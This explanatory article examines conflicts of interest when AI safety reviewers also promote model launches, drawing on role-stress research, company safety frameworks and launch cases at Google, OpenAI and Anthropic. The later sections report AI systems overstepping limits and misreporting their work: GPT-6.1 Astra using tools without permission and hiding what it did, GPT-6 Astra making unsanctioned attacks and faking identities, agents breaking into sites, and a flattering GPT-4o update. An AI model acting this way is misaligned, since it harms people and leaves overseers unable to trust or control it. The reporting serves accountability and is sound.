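# When the people who approve AI launches also promote them

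## Approving a launch, promoting it, and why the two jobs conflict

Before an AI company releases a new model, some of its staff judge whether it is safe enough. Around the same time, someone must explain the model to customers, investors and reporters, and persuade them that it is worth having. At some companies the same people do both jobs, or separate teams do them under one manager. This arrangement is appealing because the person who tested a model's safety can often talk about it best, but it also gives that person a reason to want the launch to happen.

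Suppose a safety lead must decide on Monday whether to approve a model, and is due to present it to customers on Thursday. That morning, one test comes back unclear. The model gave a few detailed answers to questions it should have refused, and the team cannot yet tell whether a fix has worked. Two more weeks would settle it. Nobody has told the lead to approve the model, but waiting means cancelling Thursday's presentation and explaining why to everyone who worked towards it.

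Monday's decision is a *launch gate*, a point where named people must approve a model before it can be released. The safety lead is a *gatekeeper*, a person or body whose approval or recommendation the gate requires. Thursday's talk is *promotion*, as are press interviews, company posts and other work to win customers, investors or public favour. To *block* a launch is to stop, delay or restrict it on safety grounds, so a two-week wait counts, as does a release to only a few vetted customers. If the chief executive launches against the lead's recommendation, that is an *override*.

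An override at least leaves a record of the disagreement that someone can find later, but a lead who decides that an unclear result is probably fine leaves no such record.

### Four ways to combine the jobs

The lead in this example has the simplest kind of *dual role*, in which one person both approves the launch and promotes it. Splitting the jobs between two people does not always remove the conflict. If the heads of safety testing and marketing answer to the same executive, that executive sets both their targets and decides how their careers advance. Even a gatekeeper who never promotes the product then has a *reporting line* (the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and advancement) that includes someone who needs the launch.

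Pay can create the same conflict. An approver who holds company shares, or whose bonus depends on shipping by a certain date, gains from a launch even without promoting it.

The conflict is easier to overlook when the safety findings are themselves sales material. A bank choosing a model wants to read that the model passed its tests, so a report that a gatekeeper wrote to support a decision ends up in the sales pitch. The gatekeeper has no formal duty to promote the model, but writing "we could not rule this out" in the report can lose the company sales, which it would not do in an internal memo.

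AI companies combine these arrangements in different ways, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a safety lead who stops presenting at launches would still own shares in the company.

### Role conflict, conflict of interest and overload

Psychologists have studied the lead's position in other workplaces since at least 1964, when Robert Kahn and colleagues published a theory of stress in organisations that treated a job as a set of expectations that other people hold. *Effects of Leader Initiating Structure* (Mitchell, 1979) explains the theory. Each worker has a "role set", the people in connected positions whose work suffers if the worker performs badly. These people form ideas about what the worker ought to do, compare them with what the worker seems to be doing, and apply pressure when the two do not match. The worker responds, they react to the response, and the cycle continues.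 This can happen without anyone behaving badly. For example, a sales director may add to the pressure by asking on Friday whether everything is on track for Thursday, which is a normal part of the job.

*Role conflict* is the strain that arises when doing one assigned job well makes another assigned job harder. Kahn's group had a wider notion with four varieties, which Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of role stress theory and recent research advances*, describe in a review about newly qualified nurses. The safety lead could meet every one of them in a week:

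- One boss asks for a thorough review and also for a fixed launch date, so a single person is making contradictory demands.
- A board committee wants more tests and the sales director wants none, so different people are making incompatible demands.
- The duties of a gatekeeper clash with the duties of a presenter. (Among nurses the usual example is work against family, but two jobs for one employer fit the definition too.)
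- The script for Thursday contains a claim that the lead, as a scientist, would not sign. Here the role clashes with the person's own values.

Only the conflict between approving a launch and presenting it comes directly from holding both jobs. A gatekeeper who never promotes anything can still face the other conflicts, so taking promotion away removes only part of the strain, and perhaps not the largest part.

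Internal auditors face a similar tension. According to Internal Auditor's *On the Frontlines Watch Dog or Guide Dog* (2025), they must stay sceptical and independent of management's agenda, but managers also ask them to advise on projects, sit on steering committees and help design controls.

A financial conflict of interest is different, though the two often occur together. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which concerns doctors and medical researchers, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest might be a patient's welfare, and the secondary interest might be money, recognition or professional advancement. The report explains that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to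 measure and regulate, not because it corrupts people more. It contrasts conflicts of interest with a "conflict of obligation", in which two duties both have a fair claim to come first and nobody can say in advance which should.

The kind of conflict the safety lead has depends on whether the company has ranked the two jobs. If reviewing and presenting are both part of the role and neither takes priority, the lead has something close to a conflict of obligation. If the company has said that safety comes first at the launch gate, then wanting the presentation to go well is a secondary interest, and the lead has a conflict of interest even without owning shares. The second reading seems better for most gatekeepers, because a launch gate makes little sense unless safety comes first.

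The National Academies committee also insisted that a conflict of interest describes a situation and does not show that anyone had a bad motive or reached a bad decision. The practical reason to judge the situation anyway is that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls with respectable reasons on either side, as when a test result is unclear.

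Bian and colleagues define overload as more work, or harder work, than a person has the resources to handle. More staff would help a lead who has four models to review in one week, but not one whose two jobs favour different answers to the same question. The two problems overlap somewhat. According to *Role Stress*, a 2022 summary from the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development, the standard account of role conflict also includes demands that a worker lacks the training or resources to meet. And a lead who spends Monday rehearsing slides, and therefore skims the test logs, has both problems.

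### What surveys of role conflict found

*Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (Rizzo, House and Lirtzman, 1970) made the theory measurable with a questionnaire. Managers' answers showed that role conflict and role ambiguity (not knowing what the job requires) are separate. According to QIC-WD, eight of the 14 items measure conflict, including "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people".

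*A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) pooled 96 articles from a field where most researchers used this questionnaire. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one, role conflict correlated at −0.48 with job satisfaction, across 37 samples and about 6,300 people, and at 0.34 with wanting to leave. These figures are corrected for measurement error. Role conflict had hardly any relation to performance, with correlations of 0.02 for objective measures, from only three samples, and −0.11 for ratings by other people. QIC-WD cites a 2008 meta-analysis that did find a modest negative link between role conflict and performance.

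The weak link between role conflict and performance is not reassuring about launch gates, because the objective measures in this literature were things like sales volume, profits and number of publications. A gatekeeper who approved every launch on schedule might do very well on the equivalent measures at an AI company. The pooled results do not show whether role conflict leads a reviewer to approve a launch that should have been blocked. Nearly all the studies were also one-off surveys, which cannot establish causation. They do support the narrower claim that people who report role conflict tend to be less satisfied and more inclined to leave. That could matter for a safety team, because if the most uncomfortable reviewers leave, the remaining ones may be those who never felt the conflict.

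The surveys suggest that written rules would do little to resolve the conflict. Formal rules and procedures were associated with much less role ambiguity (−0.49) but only slightly less role conflict (−0.11). Jackson and Schuler also cite a 1981 study by Organ and Greene in which formal rules increased conflict among employees who already had professional norms of their own. A job description that tells the lead to approve models and promote them is clear, but the two duties still conflict. Seniority was also barely related to conflict (−0.07). Workers reported less conflict where they took part in decisions (−0.37) and where their boss was considerate (−0.42), although it is hard to know which came first.

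### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can release a model that does serious harm, or block a model that would have been safe. Blocking a safe model also harms people, such as users who stay on an older version with worse safeguards. With the same evidence, a reviewer can usually make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other. A reviewer who blocks at the slightest doubt will release few harmful models but hold back many safe ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the reviewer needs better evidence, which could come from a more accurate test or more time.

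A reviewer who blocks few models does not necessarily have bad judgement. Suppose two reviewers each assess the same 100 models, 10 of which would cause serious harm. The first reviewer blocks 20 models, 8 of them harmful. The second blocks 9, and 8 of those are harmful. Both let two harmful models through, but the second reviewer is better because they block only 1 safe model, while the first blocks 12.

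If a reviewer who also promotes AI products blocks launches less often than other reviewers, that alone doesn't show that the dual role has biased their judgment. The reviewer may have grown too fond of the product, or may have heard about a problem months early by working closely with the product team and made sure the engineers fixed it before the launch review.

Outcomes would be more informative, but they are available only for models that are released. The harm from a release may become apparent sooner or later, but nobody learns whether a model that stays blocked would have been harmless. Better evidence comes from comparing how people with and without a stake judge the same material, or comparing the same kind of decision before and after the incentives change.

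### A rule for when a reviewer blocks

A small calculation shows how a dual role can shift a decision without any bad faith. The rule is only an illustration, it comes from no study, and the numbers are invented. The reviewer weighs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance of serious harm, as the reviewer believes it to be
- *L*, the cost of that harm
- *G*, the launch's value to the company
- *g*, the reviewer's own gain from the launch, such as a bonus or a successful Thursday
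- *c*, the personal cost of saying no, such as an angry boss or a name for being difficult

Launching brings *G* + *g*, minus the expected harm, *p* × *L*. Blocking brings −*c*. The reviewer therefore blocks when

*p* × *L* > *G* + *g* + *c*.

Suppose *L* is 20 and *G* is 1. With nothing personal at stake, the reviewer blocks any model with more than a 5% (1/20) chance of serious harm. If *g* and *c* are each 0.5, the right-hand side rises to 2 and the threshold to 10%. The personal stakes total only a twentieth of the harm, but they equal the launch's whole value to the company, so they double the risk the reviewer will accept.

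If the reviewer also underestimates the risk, the threshold for blocking a launch rises further. A reviewer who sees only 80% of the true risk perceives a true risk of 12.5% as 10%, and so blocks only when the true risk exceeds 12.5%. This reviewer would approve a model with a true risk of 12%, even though its expected harm is 2.4 and its value to the company is 1.

If the company removes only the reviewer's gain, the threshold falls from 12.5% to about 9.4%. If it corrects only the belief, the threshold falls to 10%. Neither change alone brings it back to 5%.

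Shares and bonuses affect *g*. Having to argue for a product may affect *p*, if people come to believe their own pitch, and a shared manager probably affects mostly *c*. Later sections examine each in turn, with evidence mostly from outside AI.

The personal terms can also make the reviewer too cautious. A company that markets itself as cautious might reward a well-publicised delay, which would make *g* negative. With *g* at −0.5 and *c* at zero, the threshold drops to 2.5%, and the reviewer blocks some launches that were worth making. The rule also assumes that the reviewer counts harm to strangers in full. A reviewer who counts only half of it has a threshold of 10% even without a bonus.

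Most blocks are also less drastic than the rule suggests. The safety lead was deciding whether to launch the model on Monday or two weeks later, not whether to scrap it. Suppose the company would lose 0.1 from the delay instead of 1, and the delay would remove the risk entirely. Waiting is then worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%. But the lead still loses 0.5 by cancelling Thursday, however short the delay is, and that raises the threshold to 3%, six times as high. On these numbers, personal losses distort the decision to delay a launch more than the decision to scrap it.

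## Who approves and who promotes at AI companies

AI companies only partly disclose the arrangements that determine how much a reviewer gains or loses from a launch. The useful questions about each company are who recommends whether to release a model, who decides, whom those people report to, and what promotional work they are known to do.

The approval columns below are based mainly on five companies' published frameworks for handling severe risks from powerful models. These are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). Anthropic and Google have since issued newer versions. Except for OpenAI's, the entries show how the companies arranged approval in 2025,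 and the details may have changed.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Oversight and reporting line | Documented promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO, or someone the CEO designates | Board committee can review; safety teams report to the VP of Research and Safety | A safety researcher, now head of safety, presented at the GPT-5 launch |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Officer reports breaches to the board | The officer gave product interviews |
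| Google DeepMind | Staff who draw up a response plan | Company safety councils | An executive co-chairs one council | None in Google's accounts of the councils |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal audit and board oversight | A responsible AI leader spoke at the Bing launch and announced products |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Senior decision-makers, not named | Not specified | None in Meta's framework |

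At all five companies, executives or councils that include them make the final decision, not safety staff alone. Some of those executives are also their company's main promoters.

### OpenAI's approval sequence

OpenAI first tests what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. Its Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

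Staff report the test results and planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. An unclear result like the one in the Monday example would be a reason to ask for more evidence. Under the framework, the group should also keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable advice for any reviewer, but it means the group is expected to weigh the downsides of delay before the executives do.

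The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can approve or reject it, and makes the final decision on launch, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a launch by delaying. This launch gate therefore strictly requires only the chief executive's approval.

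OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is also its most visible promoter. He introduced GPT-5 at its launch event in August 2025, for example. His dual role in approving and promoting launches is larger than any held by safety staff, and it would remain even if safety staff stopped presenting at launches.

Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A member who often recommends delay therefore depends on the executive whose launches were delayed to renew their term. In the rule from the previous section, this would raise *c*, the personal cost of saying no, though by how much in practice is unknown. The framework does not name the members, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether any also promote products.

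The group also recommends changes to the framework itself, and leadership again makes the decision. So an executive who wants a launch can change the standard as well as override a judgement made under it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI's leadership. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, it also said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand. The members must learn of a problem and choose to step in, and most of what they know comes from the leadership they oversee. In November 2026, OpenAI added some outside scrutiny by giving four organisations access as embedded assessors.

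An override would leave some record inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so readers of those reasons might not learn that the group had advised against the launch.

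In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Microsoft has an unrelated document of the same name. OpenAI's framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI is supposed to assign each model a tier from one to three for these risks, although it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to release the model without further safeguards.

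The newer document doesn't change the approval sequence. Under it, OpenAI writes down why a model's risks are acceptable, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. In its announcement, OpenAI called that older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document does add a second overseer in Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

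OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a risk threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This practice is useful because doubt about what a model can do automatically counts against the model, which leaves a conflicted reviewer one less decision to make. The reviewer must still judge whether the safeguards are good enough, with as much discretion as before.

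OpenAI's compliance with the document is in dispute. California's law requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, of three releases between June and September 2026, the last of them GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of them. It had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, the missing tiers make it harder for outsiders to check whether an executive launched a model against the company's own rules.

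OpenAI is also changing its Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. In September, after rating Astra Critical and releasing it, OpenAI still described the framework as its foundation. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described further reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

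### The July 2026 reorganisation and the Preparedness dispute

The frameworks describe who advises on a launch but include little about who manages the people doing the tests. OpenAI changed who manages its safety teams in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that these teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese became Vice President of Research and Safety, a new position. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024 and whose work included testing models for dangerous capabilities, was leaving. Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

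This is an example of the shared manager described earlier, except that the other job is research rather than promotion. The report lists no sales or marketing duties for Glaese. A manager responsible for research wants better models and may want them released on time, which could conflict with managing the people who test whether those models are safe. The merger could also help safety staff catch problems while a model is still in training.

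Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subject areas, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

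OpenAI rejected this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the outlet, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's article, which the outlet first published without asking OpenAI for comment, now has the denial at the top.

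Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, and they mostly dispute whether those specialists still make up a team, which is a narrower disagreement than the headlines suggest. The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are also the three that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so the company had not stopped covering any of them. It is less clear who considers the subjects together. If the cyber lead and the biology lead each found a model slightly worrying, but neither would delay the launch alone, a single team might notice that the two worries add up. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain would be the first person in the reporting line to see both, and the Safety Advisory Group would see both later, at the launch gate.

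Together, the two reports imply that the specialists answer to Jain and Jain answers to Glaese, who presumably answers to Altman through Chen. If so, the people who test for catastrophic risk are several levels below the executive who makes the final decision, and every manager in between answers to that executive.

### Approval at the other four companies

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model can be released, after staff assess its capabilities and safeguards and send them a report. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of the directors, what they decided. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy and tells the board about serious breaches. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go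 to the board through a separate route.

The officer formally has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group, because the policy gives the officer a share in the decision. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who is also a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an employee on a one-year appointment, so *c* may be low, but he also has more at stake in the company's success than almost anyone, so *g* could be high.

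Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, staff draw up a response plan when tests show a model approaching a dangerous level of capability, and governance councils review and approve it. Two of these councils are within Google DeepMind, and a third belongs to Google as a whole. In an April 2025 post, Google DeepMind said that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Google's reports on its Gemini models also describe evaluations run by people outside the team that built the model. This separates testing from development, but it does not show whether the testers and the people promoting Gemini share a manager further up.

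Microsoft's framework states most clearly what approvers must weigh. Staff send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, arguing, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh its remaining risks. The officers or their delegates then decide. Weighing benefits is sensible, but it allows commercial optimism to influence the safety decision openly, through a larger *G*. Microsoft and OpenAI have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models such as GPT-4.

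Meta's framework gives the least detail about the people involved. Research and product teams gather the evidence with reviewers from other fields, and "senior-level decision-makers" review it. The framework doesn't give the decision-makers' names or titles, so people outside Meta can't trace their reporting lines.

More is known about how Meta approves ordinary product changes. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Previously, human reviewers had to approve the changes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human review for new or complex ones. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that product managers and engineers are not mainly evaluated on privacy. These reviews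 concern features in apps such as Instagram more than the release of new models, but they show how a product team can become partly responsible for approving its own work.

### Explaining a safety result and selling a product

A safety lead who appears at a launch may only be explaining what the tests found. One way to tell is to ask whether the speaker would still have reported the results if they had been worse. If the speaker would instead have talked about something else, or not been invited, the appearance is promotion. Most appearances fall somewhere in between.

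When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, for example, it published a post and a paper on "safe-completions", a new way of training the model to handle risky questions. Older models mostly either answered or refused. The new training rewarded GPT-5 for giving the most helpful answer that was still safe, which matters when a question could come from either a student or an attacker. The researchers found GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model. Jain, who co-wrote the paper and worked in safety research at the time, also appeared in the launch broadcast.

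The paper is an explanation, with a method and a comparison that other researchers can criticise. The broadcast was promotion, regardless of what each speaker said, because OpenAI held it to win users for GPT-5. Jain was not yet head of safety, and no public document shows that she had a vote on the launch. The case therefore shows a safety researcher helping to present a product, but not that she had a role in approving it. Her public statements have also not always favoured launches. In September 2026, according to Reuters, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards.

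Kaplan's case is closer to a full dual role. He was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. He gave TIME an unflattering explanation for the model's stricter safeguards, saying that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. In a CNBC interview about the same launch, he discussed the product and the company's strategy, describing how Anthropic had moved its investment away from chatbots and towards models that could do complex work such as coding. Two weeks later, at a TechCrunch conference, he defended Anthropic's decision to restrict a coding company's access to Claude, which was a purely commercial matter.

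In the same week, Kaplan held a required approval and spoke publicly for the product. This doesn't show that he approved anything he should have blocked, and the stricter safeguards suggest that he didn't.

At Microsoft, Sarah Bird, a leader of the company's responsible AI work, spoke at the launch of the new Bing in February 2023 about how Microsoft had tested the chatbot for harmful answers. In March 2024, as chief product officer of responsible AI, Bird announced a set of safety tools for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including one that detects attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Promoting safety tools gives a safety leader less reason to approve a dangerous model than promoting the model would, but it makes it awkward to say later that the tools do not work. Microsoft's framework does not name the officers who approve models, so it is unclear whether Bird was ever one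 of them.

Google DeepMind's account of its approval process describes no promotional work by its council leaders, and Meta's describes none by its unnamed decision-makers. The jobs may be separate, or the companies may just not have written down the overlap. Sales meetings are even harder to trace because they are private. A safety lead could reassure a large customer every week without leaving any public record.

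## AI launches that were pushed through or held back

Outsiders usually learn how a company decided on a launch either from staff who disagreed with the decision and talked to reporters, or from the company's announcement that it is holding a model back. Public accounts of the rushed launches of Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4o came mainly from unhappy staff, while accounts of the decisions to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview came mainly from the companies. The staff had some reason to make the decisions look bad, and the companies had some reason to make their own look good.

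### Google's Bard, March 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable product on the market. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), the fullest account of how Google caught up, drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Employees said the leaders had decided the public might forgive a new product's flaws if Google called it an "experiment".

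That month Jen Gennai called a meeting of the group she led, which checked products against Google's AI principles. Google scored products on several measures before release. Gennai told the reviewers that child safety would still need a score of 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Lowering the standard may have been sensible for a limited trial, but it happened before the reviewers submitted their verdict on Bard, and a review that honestly applied the lower standard would show no sign of pressure.

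Google also asked ordinary employees to try the chatbot. One reported that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, but these employees had no power to stop the launch. Gennai's reviewers were closer to being gatekeepers, and in March some of them concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was potentially harmful and not ready for release. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

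Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

Other accounts describe her changes differently. The New York Times reported on 7 April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai had removed this recommendation and played down the risks before senior leaders saw the document. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks. An anonymous former employee also said in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* that Gennai had edited the reviews. Google replied that these were "old claims that reflect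 a single former employee's view".

Nobody seems to dispute that reviewers had serious concerns, that Gennai changed their document, or that Google launched anyway. It is unclear whether senior leaders knew the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they did, they knowingly overrode a recommendation. If Gennai had removed that recommendation, they received only a list of risks, which would be worse for a launch gate because no senior leader would have had to take responsibility for overruling the reviewers. Comparing the original document with the edited one would show whether the recommendation was removed.

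Gennai also spoke publicly for Google's AI principles, which makes her a mild case of the dual role. But speaking for a company's principles is different from selling its chatbot, and none of these accounts describes her promoting Bard. Pressure from above explains the decision at least as well as her dual role does. Workers told Bloomberg that safety and ethics staff had instructions not to get in the way of new AI tools. One former employee said trying to work on fairness had affected their performance review, and the Fox source said promotion at Google depended on launching products.

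Some employees believed that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Bloomberg's report, published about a month after the launch, described no injuries from Bard's advice, but a month is a short time, and someone who followed bad diving advice might never tell Google. Still, the evidence that Google set aside a negative review is much stronger than the evidence that the launch did serious harm.

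### OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later The Washington Post described the preparations, citing three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date. Some safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, which they finished in a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before that testing began, and one of the three complained that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

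A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had also held back some multimedia features for more safety work. A representative of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but accepted that the timing had been tight and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

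Both sides agree about the week but disagree about whether it was enough. The party is fairly weak evidence, since companies plan events in advance, but it does suggest that the leaders expected the tests to go well. A tester with an unclear result would have been in much the same position as the safety lead with a presentation on Thursday.

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis had found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. But in its own safety report that August, OpenAI had rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline "medium" and the other risks it tracked as "low". Its rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium. If those ratings were right, OpenAI could have launched GPT-4o under its own rules even after a longer test.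 A hurried review can still reach the right answer, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the review could have caught a dangerous model.

A later update to GPT-4o is better documented, because OpenAI itself described the mistake. In April 2025 some expert testers said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard tests looked good and people who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it on 25 April. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a post that May, the company called the launch the wrong decision and said that it would treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking future releases. The testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable numbers, some of which measured how much people liked the product, and this can happen even when nobody who approves a launch also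 promotes it.

### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was using safety results to sell its models. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the model it released that September, introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means that a model does what people intend. The announcement included results from a new test, which OpenAI had built after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time when running without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

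On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Jain, now OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not keep closely enough to the scope of its task and did not report its work accurately. Citing the Journal's interview with Jain, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model had used outside tools and services without asking permission and had tried to hide what it had and had not done. Jain also told the Journal that the model had scored below its predecessor in two safety evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the Journal did not name the evaluations.

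Each failing makes the other more serious. When an agent deletes the wrong files, the user can often restore them if the agent admits it, but may not notice until the backups are gone if the agent reports that everything went smoothly.

The first failing was also close to something OpenAI wanted. The company was trying to build an agent that could work for longer without help, so the agent had to keep going when it met an obstacle. But an agent that keeps trying may respond to a locked folder by looking for another way in. Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). A gatekeeper who asks for a more cautious agent is therefore also asking for one that finishes fewer tasks, which makes it harder to separate the safety judgement from the commercial one.

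It is unclear who made the decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and Jain explained it to the press. The chief executive has the final say under OpenAI's approval sequence, but the news reports did not describe any recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The safety staff may have insisted on a block that Altman did not want, or everyone may have agreed. If everyone agreed, the episode did little to test whether OpenAI's gatekeepers can stop a launch that its executives want.

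OpenAI also had more reason to be cautious than Google had in 2023. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Releasing a new agent that exceeded its instructions would have been very embarrassing then. But blocking the model also had drawbacks. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company might otherwise have announced the model, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

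The delay was short. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This looks like a milder form of the second failing Jain had named. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

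### Whether OpenAI should have decided alone

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should be making it. Jackson argued this partly on the grounds that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

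Jackson's broader argument would apply even to a company with a spotless record. Every developer profits from having the best model on the market, and when one holds back, its rivals can take its customers. Public safety then depends on the restraint of the least careful company that can build such a model. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

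A finding from the same day supports the worry about leaving this to developers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model's actions included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The finding does not refute the 0% figure in OpenAI's launch announcement, because the institute used a different test and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. But it does show that one good score is limited evidence when the company selling the model has chosen the test.

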